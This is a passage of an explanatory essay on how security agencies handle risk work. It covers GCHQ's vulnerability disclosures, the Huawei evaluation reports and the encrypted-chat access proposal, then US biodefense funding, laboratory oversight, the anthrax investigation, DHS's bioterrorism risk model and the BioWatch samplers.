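- GCHQ caught an adversary using the flaw and reported it.

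Weaver, a computer security researcher, thought that any of these would reflect well on GCHQ, but they would lead to very different conclusions about the Equities Process. The first would be strong evidence that GCHQ prioritises defence, since it would have given up a powerful tool that nobody else was known to have. The second would mean that the agency had left the public exposed while it used the flaw, and acted only when the danger grew. In the third, the decision would have been easy, because an enemy already knew about the flaw and British computers needed protection.

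GCHQ had not said which was true when Weaver wrote. He argued that it could safely say, because any adversary involved would already know what had happened. That may be slightly optimistic, since an adversary could know that its attack had failed without knowing that GCHQ had caught it. Whichever was true, the disclosure protected millions of computers, and it shows that GCHQ will sometimes give up a flaw of this quality.

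Cases like BlueKeep are also a selective sample. Hannigan said that companies usually decide whether to credit GCHQ, and that in most cases it makes sense not to. The public therefore hears about only some of the flaws that GCHQ reports, and about none that it keeps secret.

### The Huawei reports

The NCSC's most detailed public risk work concerned Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied equipment for Britain's telephone networks. In 2010 Huawei and the government opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists searched the company's products for weaknesses. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. From 2014 a board oversaw the work and reported every year to the government's national security adviser. Martin chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government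 and British telecoms companies.

By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff and had completed 39 product evaluations that year. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) found that Huawei's way of developing software had brought "significantly increased risk" to British operators, and that the company had made no material progress on problems the board had raised a year earlier. The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks over the long term. All the board's members, including the one from Huawei, agreed to the report.

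The board decided it did not need a confidential annex and published its full analysis. It included technical detail partly to help telecoms companies that were not represented on the board but might be using the same equipment. Those companies would not have learned of the risks from a secret report to ministers.

Outsiders still had to trust the evaluators, because only cleared staff could examine Huawei's code and only the NCSC decided which products mattered to national security. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked whether the evaluation centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters and found no major concerns, but it did not check whether the centre's technical findings were right.

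GCHQ also risked relatively little by being candid about Huawei, because the reports criticised a foreign company's engineering and did not discuss any flaw that GCHQ might have been using itself. The reports are good evidence that an intelligence agency can publish unwelcome findings about someone else's products, but weaker evidence of how open it would be about its own conduct.

### Public services and freedom of information

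The NCSC also runs Active Cyber Defence, a group of automated services it launched in 2017. One of them finds websites that imitate banks or government departments to steal passwords, and sends takedown requests to the companies hosting them. Levy's first annual review of the programme, *Active Cyber Defence – One Year On* (2018), reported that 121,479 such sites had been removed from British hosts and that Britain's share of these sites worldwide had fallen.

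Outsiders can use these numbers to follow the programme from year to year, which nobody could have done with CESG. The numbers do not measure how much fraud the NCSC prevented, because some criminals may have moved their sites abroad. The NCSC later made broader claims. Its *Annual Review 2023* credits the programme with preventing "millions" of attacks from reaching Britain, a total that depends heavily on what counts as an attack.

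The centre also publishes practical advice. It listed steps for organisations to take after Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022, according to its review of that year. In 2023 it joined allied agencies in naming the flaws that attackers had used most. In November 2018, after a trial with invited researchers, the centre opened a web page where anyone could report a weakness in a government system, SecurityWeek reported.

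But the NCSC chooses everything it publishes. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents from most public bodies, does not cover GCHQ or the NCSC. The Act also exempts information that other departments received from GCHQ. Even the publicly available Huawei report carried a notice on every page that its contents were exempt. When the NCSC absorbed CERT-UK, it took over work that had belonged to the Cabinet Office, which the Act does cover.

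Much of what the public knows about Dual_EC comes from emails that NIST had to release under American freedom of information law. If GCHQ had influenced a British standard in the same way, researchers would have had a much harder time reconstructing what happened. The Commissioner can see GCHQ's files, but works mostly in secret and reports to the Prime Minister, who decides whether any passage is too sensitive to publish.

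### The proposal for silent access to encrypted chats

In the month that GCHQ published the Equities Process, Levy and Crispin Robinson, GCHQ's technical director for codebreaking, proposed a way for the authorities to read encrypted messages. They set it out in an essay, *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018).

Services such as WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation hold the keys to read it. The company usually tells each phone which other devices belong to the conversation. Levy and Robinson suggested that a company could respond to a warrant by adding a government listener without notifying the suspect. The suspect's phone would then encrypt a copy of each message for the listener. Nobody would have to break the encryption or weaken it for other users, and Levy and Robinson compared the method to a traditional wiretap.

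In May 2019, 47 companies, civil liberties organisations and security experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, published an open letter against the idea. They argued that a company would have to change its software so that it could mislead users about who was in a conversation. Every user would then have reason to doubt what the app showed, and a criminal or dishonest employee might exploit the hidden feature. Levy answered that the proposal was hypothetical and that he and Robinson had meant it to start a discussion.

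The proposal was awkward for the NCSC because its technical director had helped to write it. Levy's job depended on companies and the public trusting his security advice, and he was asking companies to deceive some of their users. A defensive agency with no ties to spies would have had less reason to suggest this, though NIST, a civilian body, had agreed to hold half of the keys for the Clipper chip. Martin defended encryption more firmly after leaving the NCSC in 2020. In a lecture the following year, he argued that if nobody could find a workable technical compromise, end-to-end encryption should continue without legal restrictions.

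Levy and Robinson at least published the idea before anyone had built it, which gave critics a chance to challenge it that the NSA never gave cryptographers with Dual_EC. A later dispute, over the Home Secretary's legal power to order a company to maintain the technical ability to comply with warrants, was less open. In April 2025 a tribunal revealed that Apple was challenging the use of this power. The Commissioner welcomed the decision to make the bare facts public, and objected to calling such access a "backdoor" because the authorities need separate approval to obtain any data. Moving the NCSC out of GCHQ would not have prevented the dispute, because the power belongs to the Home Secretary.

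### Which features made the difference

The NCSC shows that an intelligence agency can do public risk work. It published damaging findings about a major supplier and reported at least one flaw that GCHQ's spies would have valued.

The centre's position inside GCHQ cannot explain that openness, since CESG had held the same position for almost fifty years and stayed obscure. The job and the people doing it changed in 2016. Ministers told the centre to advise the whole country, and Martin and Levy explained its work in public under their own names. The Snowden leaks had also made it harder for GCHQ to stay silent, and Hannigan recalled "a tidal wave of incidents" that companies could not handle without advice. That pressure might have made CESG somewhat more open even without a new name.

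The handling of flaws probably also improved because defenders chaired the main meetings and an outside judge could read the files. The judge's inspections produced better records within two years, but the judge first became involved because GCHQ invited him, which another director might not have done. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, has suggested the NCSC as a model for the United States. Hannigan thought the larger American economy would make the NCSC harder to copy, because even in Britain it struggled to find enough experts from each industry.

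The NCSC's place inside GCHQ does matter for the secrecy that remains, which is mostly where GCHQ's missions of gathering intelligence and protecting systems conflict. A civilian centre would probably have come under freedom of information law, as the Cabinet Office does, but it might have seen fewer of the security flaws that GCHQ finds. Britain put its AI Security Institute in a civilian department, so it has not treated the NCSC as a model for all technical risk work.

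GCHQ could be more open about the security flaws it knows about without moving the NCSC. In 2018, Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure suggested that it publish how many flaws it discloses and how many it keeps. IPCO's accounts of the process for 2019 to 2022 contain neither number. The US government has since published a count of the flaws it disclosed in one year, without identifying any of them.

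## The anthrax letters and the growth of US biodefense laboratories

Unlike cyber defence, which developed alongside codebreaking, modern US biodefense grew mainly out of a single crime. In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Two of the dead were postal workers in Washington, and their sorting centre stayed closed for more than two years.

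The notes inside carried the date 11 September and the words "Death to America". In the early years investigators did not know whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or one person had sent the letters. Congress and the Bush administration prepared for all three.

### The money

The administration gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH) the lead in developing drugs and vaccines against a biological attack, as NIH (2005) told a House subcommittee. Most of the new research money, which could have gone to the Pentagon or Homeland Security, went to NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) argued that another agency might not have "embraced" academic scientists.

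The table shows how spending outside the Defense Department changed, in millions of dollars. It combines the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's figures for each department with its figures for NIH.

| Fiscal year | Biodefense spending outside Defense | NIH | NIH share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 593 | 53 | 9% |
| 2002 | 3,924 | 290 | 7% |
| 2003 | 4,551 | 1,553 | 34% |
| 2004 | 5,960 | 1,822 | 31% |
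| 2005 | 8,174 | 1,743 | 21% |
| 2006 | 5,043 | 1,689 | 33% |
| 2007 (estimate) | 4,816 | 1,636 | 34% |
| 2008 (request) | 5,080 | 1,629 | 32% |

The first increase mostly paid for medicines and for state and local health departments. Research spending caught up a year later. The peaks in 2004 and 2005 come from Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines. Efforts to stop people from acquiring biological weapons, such as finding peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, received less than 2 percent of federal biodefense money over the eight years.

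Spending stayed high long after the attack. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) counted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefense from 2001 to 2014, including the amount requested for the final year. About $64.9 billion went to programmes that also had other goals, such as basic research on infection or preparing hospitals for disasters. The security framing therefore supported a good deal of ordinary science and medicine, though it is hard to say how much because Sell and Watson included a whole programme in the $64.9 billion if it had any purpose beyond biodefense.

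### Project BioShield and the VaxGen contract

Drug companies had little reason to develop a new anthrax vaccine, since hardly anyone except the government would buy it. Under BioShield, which Congress set up in 2004, the health department could promise to buy a product up to eight years before regulators were likely to license it. Congress provided $5.6 billion for ten years, in instalments for 2004, 2005 and 2009. The money was in Homeland Security's budget, but the health department chose the products.

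The first and largest contract went to VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, in November 2004. It was worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The health department cancelled it two years later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, had refused to let a clinical trial begin because of doubts about the vaccine's stability, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006).

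GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) blamed both the government and VaxGen. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years, which industry experts thought unrealistic even for a large manufacturer. Health officials said they had been 80 to 90 percent confident of success, but they had based this on personal judgement and had no objective measure of how far the vaccine had developed. VaxGen's managers took the contract knowing that their chances were limited. The FDA had also not yet decided what tests the vaccine would need for emergency use.

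The auditors also found waste in the stockpile of the older vaccine, BioThrax. Doses worth more than $12 million had expired, and the government stood to lose over $100 million a year. The Pentagon was vaccinating troops with the same product and could have used many of the doses before they expired, but it kept a separate stock.

A civilian department made these mistakes, so a security agency's secrecy cannot explain them. The security framing probably contributed, since officials told GAO they had felt an urgency to show the public that a better vaccine was coming. A Pentagon programme might have wasted fewer doses of BioThrax, but it would have faced the same pressure for a quick result. The civilian setting helped the auditors interview everyone involved and publish their findings within a year of the cancellation.

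### More laboratories and more people with access

After the letters, NIAID found a shortage of laboratories that could safely handle dangerous germs. The government classifies laboratories by biosafety level. Level 3 is for agents that may spread through the air and kill, such as anthrax, and level 4 is for those with no effective vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola. Reports call laboratories at either level high-containment laboratories.

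For most of the previous half-century, the only American level 4 laboratories were at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. By 2001 there were five. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes 2007), GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, put the number at 15, including at least one still in planning. Universities, a state and a private institute now had them too.

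Nobody knew how many level 3 laboratories there were. The 1,356 that worked with select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession the government restricts, had to register. About two thirds of these were outside the federal government. State public health services had increased the number of their level 3 laboratories from 69 in 2001 to 139 in 2003.

Every new laboratory needs scientists, technicians and support staff, and some of them need access to the pathogens. Suppose that background checks miss one dangerous person in every 5,000. A programme with 1,000 cleared workers would have about a one in five chance of employing such a person, while a programme with 10,000 would expect to employ two. Screening would have to improve as fast as the workforce grows to keep the total danger from rising. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*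 warned that the new laboratories could serve as a source of materials or training for an attack.

Accidents also become more likely. Experts told Rhodes that every high-containment laboratory has some risk of accidents from human error, and that the risk is higher at new laboratories with inexperienced staff.

### Nobody in charge of the combined risk

GAO asked twelve federal agencies whether they tracked all the high-containment laboratories in the country. None did, and none knew how many there were. The select agent rules required each registered institution to assess its own risks, but no agency was responsible for assessing the combined risk. Police work suffered too, because the FBI needed to know where the laboratories were to trace germs used in a crime. Britain's inspectors would later ask GCHQ a question similar to GAO's about the software flaws it was keeping secret.

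An infection at Texas A&M University showed how much the government relied on laboratories to report their own failures. In February 2006 a researcher there caught brucellosis, normally an animal disease, while helping with an experiment she had not been specifically trained for. CDC inspectors visited 13 days later, before anyone knew she was infected, and doctors did not confirm the disease until April. The university did not report the infection to the CDC, although the law required it to. When GAO staff visited that November and asked whether anyone had been exposed, the officials who knew did not tell them.

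The case became public in 2007 because the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, had requested the university's records under Texas law. A similar request would probably have failed at a laboratory doing classified work. Even without classification, the university had strong reasons to keep quiet, since a laboratory that reports an accident can get bad publicity and lose its grants.

At a hearing that October, Congressman Bart Stupak complained that "no one in federal government knows how many" laboratories there were, according to CIDRAP's *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*. Homeland Security, which ran some of them, had declined to appear.

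Years of warnings changed little. In 2009 GAO found that the laboratories and their workforce were still growing and that no agency regulated safety in all of them. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that in July 2014, after dangerous lapses at the CDC's own laboratories, GAO again called oversight fragmented and self-policing. Each agency had built laboratories for its own mission with whatever money Congress approved, and nobody had drawn up a national plan.

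Both civilian agencies, such as the CDC, and military ones had safety lapses. In 2015 a private company discovered that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax that its staff believed was dead. Oversight fell short more because money was spent rapidly through many agencies than because of which agency ran any one laboratory.

### The FBI's case against an Army scientist

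By 2007, the FBI and its outside laboratories had traced the anthrax in the letters to a flask at the Army institute at Fort Detrick. Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had created and looked after its contents. Investigators questioned everyone with access to the flask and ruled out all but Ivins. They also cited his long hours alone in the laboratory just before the mailings, and statements he made that seemed to show a guilty conscience. They believed his motive was fear that his life's work was about to fail. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges. The Department of Justice concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in February 2010.

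If this is right, the attack that led to the build-up came from inside the existing biodefense programme. The case suggests that a security agency's vetting and guarded buildings may not stop a trusted employee. More laboratories might also make a future attack harder to solve, because the FBI narrowed its list of suspects by establishing that few people had access to one flask.

The investigation had already harmed an innocent man, Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute. In 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in him. He had never had access to the rooms that held the flask, and the genetic evidence eventually cleared him. The government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

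No court ever tested the evidence against Ivins. The closest substitute was an outside scientific review, which the FBI requested in 2008. That review, the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic tests were consistent with the Army flask as the source, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had stated.

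The FBI had looked for four mutations that appeared in both the letters and the flask. The committee said that some of these could have arisen separately in another batch, and that investigators had not properly explored this possibility. The FBI had also given laboratories imprecise instructions for submitting comparison samples, so it could not be sure that every laboratory had prepared its samples in the same way. Even if the flask was the original source, someone must have grown a new batch from it before mailing the letters.

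The committee took no view on whether Ivins was guilty, and it did not examine the evidence from interviews, emails or laboratory hours. Its findings weaken one part of the case but do not implicate anyone else. The committee received another 641 pages from the FBI only at the end of its study, along with its first information about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. It recommended a fuller review of that material, including the classified documents. The FBI deserves some credit for inviting the review, but it also decided which questions the committee could ask.

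### Biology's equities problem

Spies may exploit software flaws, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons altogether. Biodefense still faces a related conflict, because research that shows how an attack might succeed can help attackers as well as defenders, and foreign governments may mistake it for weapons work.

Disclosure also protects people more slowly in biology than in computing. Microsoft can release a patch within weeks, but a new vaccine usually takes years. Publishing a biological weakness may leave the public exposed to it for much of that time, so the case for secrecy is stronger than it is for most software flaws.

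The treaty allows protective research and has no inspectors. A project's legality can depend on its purpose, which outsiders struggle to judge if the project is secret. A week before the September 11 attacks, the New York Times reported three such projects. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment. Neither project involved dangerous germs. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed.

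Officials said the government needed to know what an enemy could do and whether the American vaccine would still work. This was a serious argument, because the Soviet Union had joined the treaty and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme, which showed that the United States could not rely on other countries' promises.

Critics replied that the treaty's ban on weapons has no clear exception for copies made for study, and that the United States would have protested if Iran had done the same. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members make to reassure one another. The location of the work mattered here because intelligence and defence agencies ran all three projects under their own secrecy rules, and a civilian health institute would have had little reason to copy a bomb.

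After 2001 Homeland Security began similar work, called threat characterisation, at its National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center. The laboratory is on the same base as the Army institute where Ivins worked. Supporters of the work argue that the government needs to know which threats are realistic to choose sensibly which vaccines to buy. In 2004 three arms control specialists warned that other countries could interpret the planned research as a weapons programme. One of them, James Leonard, had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. Homeland Security answered that the work was purely defensive and set up a panel of its own senior officials to check that projects complied with the treaty.

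An internal panel can stop a bad project but can hardly reassure a foreign government. Outsiders could not even track the spending. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that public documents for 2008 did not separate biological from chemical work in the relevant division. Sell and Watson traced about $120 million for a threat assessment programme in the budgets for 2011 to 2014, but Homeland Security could not give them complete data. Some of these gaps were probably due to poor bookkeeping, since Congress had withheld $110 million from the department's research directorate until it explained its spending.

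### What the build-up produced

Defenders of the build-up point first to the stockpile. BARDA, the health department office that runs BioShield, lists nine contracts and 17 products against six threats, some of them chemical or nuclear, in its *CBRN Medical Countermeasures Stockpile Building Programs*. Gaps remained ten years after the fund began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014). No large biological attack has followed, so nobody can say how many lives these products would save in one.

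Natural epidemics provide a better test. In June 2007 the health department agreed to pay Bavarian Nordic, a Danish company, $500 million for 20 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine. When mpox, a related disease, spread in 2022, it became the main vaccine used against the disease in the United States. But most of the doses bought years earlier had expired, and clinics ran short. The new laboratories were also useful. One of the largest, in Galveston, Texas, helped Pfizer test its Covid-19 vaccine in 2020.

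NIAID also spent some of its biodefense money on research into ordinary diseases such as tuberculosis and food poisoning. Its spending on salmonella research outside its own laboratories rose by 270 percent between 2000 and 2004. A grant for a drug against one biological threat may also help researchers find treatments for related germs.

### Evidence that it displaced other work

Many scientists thought the priorities were wrong. In 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter to NIH's director, which Miller, in *Scientists*, described as a complaint that biodefense had forced deep cuts in grants for basic research. According to the letter, between 1996–2000 and the period since 2001, grants for work on likely bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497, while grants for work on other disease-causing microbes fell by 27 percent and those for work on microbes used as laboratory models fell by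 41 percent. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that another 77 scientists, all at NIH, then joined the criticism.

NIAID pointed out two flaws in the letter's statistics. The signatories had counted grants from only four review panels, although by 2004 thirty panels were reviewing NIAID's grants in bacterial physiology. The second period they compared was also eight months shorter than the first. According to NIAID's full figures, its budget for non-biodefense research grew from about $2.0 billion in 2001 to $2.6 billion in 2005. The institute also argued that NIH would never have received the biodefense money for any other purpose.

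NIAID was defending its own budget, though, and its figures partly support the critics. Between 2003 and 2005, its biodefense research grants rose from 491 to an estimated 887, while its other research grants fell from 3,478 to 3,280. NIAID attributed the fall to inflation and a nearly flat budget. Biodefense received most of the growth in funding, which gave scientists a reason to change fields, though it may not have taken money from existing programmes.

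State and local health departments had a similar experience. After 2001 many public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and began operating around the clock, but the history *Giants on Clay Feet* calls this surge brief. Sell and Watson found that by 2014 the proposed federal budget for state and local preparedness was 30 percent below its 2002 level. Departments that had used the money to hire epidemiologists then had to find other funds or lay them off.

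The clearest example of displacement is the smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003. The government hoped to vaccinate about half a million health workers in case terrorists had obtained the virus, but fewer than 40,000 took part. Local health departments reported that the campaign pulled nurses and other staff away from routine work such as tuberculosis control and childhood vaccination. The harm came from treating a remote threat as urgent, and moving the campaign to another civilian agency would have made little difference because civilian health agencies already ran it.

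### The two laboratories at Porton Down

Britain has civil and military laboratories side by side at Porton Down in Wiltshire. The Ministry of Defence ran both until 1979, when the government transferred the main microbiology laboratory to the public health service. That laboratory is now part of the UK Health Security Agency and works mostly on natural disease. The military laboratory, known as Dstl, studies chemical and biological threats to the armed forces.

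This arrangement lets the two staffs share expertise while answering to different ministers. The civil scientists can publish and work with foreign health services without speaking for the armed forces. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers both laboratories but not GCHQ, although Dstl can withhold a great deal on security grounds. The division does not settle what Dstl should study in secret, so a smaller version of the treaty problem remains there.

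Britain also had laws that helped its government keep track of high-containment work, while the United States did not, according to The Scientist's report on GAO's findings. Despite these laws, foot-and-mouth virus escaped in 2007 from Pirbright, a civil research site in Surrey, and infected cattle nearby. Britain had no anthrax attack and no sudden increase in biodefense funding, which may explain its better records as much as the separation at Porton Down does.

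## Bioterrorism risk assessment and the BioWatch detectors

US officials had billions of dollars to spend on biodefense and had to decide which germs to prepare for first. In 2004 President Bush directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006, and the National Research Council, which convenes outside scientists to advise the government, reviewed the method. DHS also ran BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to give early warning of an attack, and congressional auditors at GAO examined that program. Both reviews let outsiders judge how well a security agency had done its risk work.

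### How the 2006 assessment worked

The assessment ranked 28 germs and toxins by the number of deaths to expect from each. Its designers borrowed the method from nuclear safety engineers, who trace the chains of failures that could lead to a reactor accident. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the Council's review, describes a calculation that went roughly like this:

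1. Take one germ, such as anthrax, and assume that terrorists have chosen it.
2. Divide the attack into stages, such as choosing a target, obtaining the germ, growing it and transporting it without getting caught. The full assessment had 17 stages.
3. Ask experts how likely each outcome is at each stage. There were eight types of target, for example, including large buildings, food and letters.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path through the stages.
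5. Multiply the result by the number of people that such an attack would kill.
6. Add up all the paths for that germ, and weight the total by the chance that terrorists would choose it.

Suppose terrorists have a 1 in 5 chance of obtaining a germ, a 1 in 10 chance of growing enough of it and a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding arrest. The chance that they do all three is 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 100. If the attack would kill 5,000 people, this path adds 50 expected deaths to the germ's total.

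In the real assessment, a typical path had a probability of around one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands or more, and one germ had 192,928 paths. The ranking came from multiplying very large death tolls by tiny probabilities that nobody could check.

### What the reviewers found

The Council's committee advised Homeland Security in 2008 not to base any decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected a long list of faults. Many of these came from needless complexity. Experts had to estimate a range of values for each probability, and the software then drew 500 versions of every tree from those ranges. The committee showed that the averages alone would have given the same expected number of deaths. For example, if an expert thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, the calculation can use 20 percent. The model of how disease would spread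 after an attack also needed more detailed data than scientists had for any germ in the assessment.

The assessment also miscalculated the expected number of successful attacks in a series. If each attempt after a first successful attack succeeds with probability *λ*, and the attacks end with the first failure, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 + *λ* + *λ*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *λ*). The assessment used 1 + *λ*/(1 + *λ*)² instead. If *λ* is 0.9, the correct answer is 10 attacks, but this formula gives 1.25. The committee pointed out the error in October 2006 while visiting Battelle, the Ohio contractor that had built the model. Battelle then produced a second formula, which gives 91. The committee chose 0.9 only as an illustration, and for small values of *λ* all three formulas nearly agree.

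The documentation was also poor. The department's report did not define all its variables or contain a complete mathematical model, though the department wrote one when the committee asked. The report also gave each germ's risk only as a share of the total for all 28, without giving the total. A reader could see that one germ was riskier than another, but not whether either was likely to kill ten people or ten thousand. If new alarms and quarantines cut the expected deaths from every germ by two thirds, the published shares would stay the same.

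### An attacker who adapts

The committee's most fundamental objection was that the assessment gave terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as if they were weather. Unlike a storm, a terrorist can respond to defences, for example by choosing another building after seeing guards at the first. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the National Academies' review, argues that a model should work out these choices from what the attackers want and what defences they can see.

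For example, suppose terrorists plan to attack either a railway station, where they would kill 1,000 people, or a stadium, where they would kill 800. Experts put the chance of an attack on the station at 60 percent and on the stadium at 40 percent. The government can spend all its money on protecting the station or divide it between the two.

| Plan | Deaths in a station attack | Deaths in a stadium attack | Expected deaths with fixed 60/40 odds | Deaths if terrorists pick the deadlier target |
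|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,000 | 800 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Protect the station only | 200 | 800 | 440 | 800 |
| Protect both partly | 650 | 550 | 610 | 650 |

Dividing the money is the better plan because, if the government protects only the station, terrorists who notice the new defences will go to the stadium and kill 800 people. A government that treats the odds as fixed will miss this and protect only the station, because doing so seems to cut expected deaths by more than half.

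The committee suggested several ways to model this. One treats defence as a sequence of three decisions. The government first chooses its defences, *d*, terrorists see them and choose the attack, *a*, that would do most damage, and the government then responds with whatever it has in place, *m*. The best defence is the one that gives the smallest value of

max over *a* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − the most that any response *m* can save]

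The last column of the table uses the same logic but leaves out the final response. The committee also recommended "red teaming", in which people play the terrorists and try to beat the defences. This is a fairly cheap way to find what planners have overlooked, but it cannot show how to divide a budget.

### The department's reply

Homeland Security disputed much of this. In a technical rebuttal, DHS (2008) admitted only one mathematical mistake, since corrected, which it said had not affected the results. It also said the committee had largely ignored a simpler analysis in the same report, which confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the ranking. That agreement is a fair reason not to dismiss the whole ranking, although the two methods could agree because they share the same doubtful estimates.

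The department responded to the criticism about adaptive attackers by saying that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. One committee member had accepted at a meeting that analysts might do this. The department also thought it unrealistic to assume that terrorists would always know which attack would kill the most people, since even the government's sophisticated models might not always predict an attack's consequences correctly. Several outside risk experts it consulted thought event trees were a reasonable tool for studying terrorism.

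The objection about terrorists' knowledge has some merit. Suppose the terrorists in the example might notice the defences and switch to the deadlier target, and that otherwise the 60/40 odds still hold. Dividing the money is then the better plan only if the chance that they notice and switch is above about 53 percent. Protecting the station could be the right choice if the defence is secret or the enemy is careless.

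But the reply about intelligence analysts does not solve the main problem. Even if analysts correctly estimate what terrorists would do today, their estimates will be out of date once the government buys new defences, and the government wanted the assessment to help it decide what to buy.

Access to intelligence is still a real argument for doing such work in a security agency. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the assessment a significant computational advance but criticised it for stressing technology over what actual adversaries wanted and were able to do. A civilian institute would have had even less information about those adversaries. But the Council understood from the documentation that most of the experts who supplied estimates came from Battelle, so the department may not have made full use of its access to intelligence.

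### What had changed by 2010

Homeland Security accepted some of the advice. It defined its technical terms, planned to consult a wider range of experts and include economic damage, and budgeted for research on other ways to model attackers. At Congress's request, another committee then examined risk analysis across the department. Its report, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), called the response to the earlier review "incremental". The department still planned to use estimated probabilities for terrorists' choices, and the model was so complicated that only Battelle could run it.

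BARDA, the health department office that buys drugs and vaccines against biological attack, was one of the assessment's main customers but had declined to rely on it. It received the 2006 and 2008 results as documents, without the software or the main data, so its staff couldn't regroup the results to answer their own questions. They wanted to know, for example, which attacks would leave many people needing help to breathe, because the same equipment could prepare hospitals for all of them. A Homeland Security official told the committee that other customers, including the Defense Department, were satisfied.

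The problems went beyond biology. Staff showed the committee a scoring system that gave a high metal fence with barbed wire 71 points and a six-foot wooden fence 13, but nobody could say whether the ratio between the scores meant anything. Another model gave threat ratings to four significant figures, although the ratings came from experts' rough guesses. The committee found that none of the department's methods for analysing terrorism was good enough yet to support its decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

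Homeland Security's work on floods, earthquakes and hurricanes was much better. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the department, used models close to the state of the art. Its analysts could compare predictions with real disasters, and anyone could download the software. A security department can therefore do good risk analysis when it has good data and works in the open. But FEMA had an easier subject, because engineers have studied floods for more than a century and floods involve no adversary who plans around defenses.

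### The BioWatch samplers

BioWatch began in 2003, two years after the anthrax letters. Its samplers draw air through filters. Workers collect the filters by hand and take them to laboratories, which test them for the genetic material of certain germs. According to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), the system covered more than 30 cities, cost nearly $87 million a year and took 12 to 36 hours to detect a germ. Federal News Network reported that the second-generation equipment could detect only five agents.

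A warning that came a day and a half after an attack could still be useful, because without samplers officials might not learn of the attack until people fell ill several days later, when treatment could be less effective. The system was meant for large attacks, and officials told GAO that it could detect one big enough to cause 10,000 casualties.

GAO could not confirm this. Twelve years after the first samplers went up, the department had still not set performance requirements for them, such as how small a release they should detect and how reliably. It had commissioned four main tests, but without such requirements it could not say whether the system had passed. Officials relied on computer simulations, none of which combined the test results into an overall estimate of the system's ability to detect a catastrophic attack. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council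 had traced some of the uncertainty to the programme's rapid initial deployment, which left too little time for testing.

### What the alarms meant

When a laboratory finds a target germ's genetic material on a filter, it reports a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and local and federal officials must then decide whether an attack has happened. GAO found that the system had given dozens of false alarms, according to the public radio station WUSF (2015).

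A Homeland Security official told a House panel that some of the alarms occurred because the tests were picking up harmless, naturally occurring relatives of dangerous germs, according to Defense Daily's *BioWatch Improvements*. On this view, the laboratory had made no mistake, because the biological material it found was real. The department was working with the Pentagon on tests that would tell these relatives apart from real threats.

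The distinction helps engineers, who would fix a contaminated laboratory differently from a test that cannot tell two bacteria apart. It helps less when a city official is deciding whether to close a subway. Each alarm of either kind also gives officials more reason to hesitate at the next one.

Some false alarms are almost unavoidable when attacks are so rare. By 2026 BioWatch was collecting filters from more than 600 samplers every day, or at least 219,000 filters a year. If tests wrongly flagged only one filter in 20,000, there would be about 11 false alarms a year. If an attack happened once every 20 years, officials would face about 220 false alarms for each attack.

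### The attempts to replace it

Homeland Security hoped that a third generation of detectors would solve the problem of delay. Each device would be a "lab-in-a-box" that collected air, tested it and sent the result automatically, in under six hours. Defense Daily's *Life-Cycle Cost Of Next-Generation DHS Bio-Detection Program Pegged At $5.7 Billion* reported the estimated cost of developing, buying and running the system over its lifetime. The department cancelled the system in April 2014, after difficulties with testing and a study of the alternatives from which it concluded that the advantages did not justify the cost.

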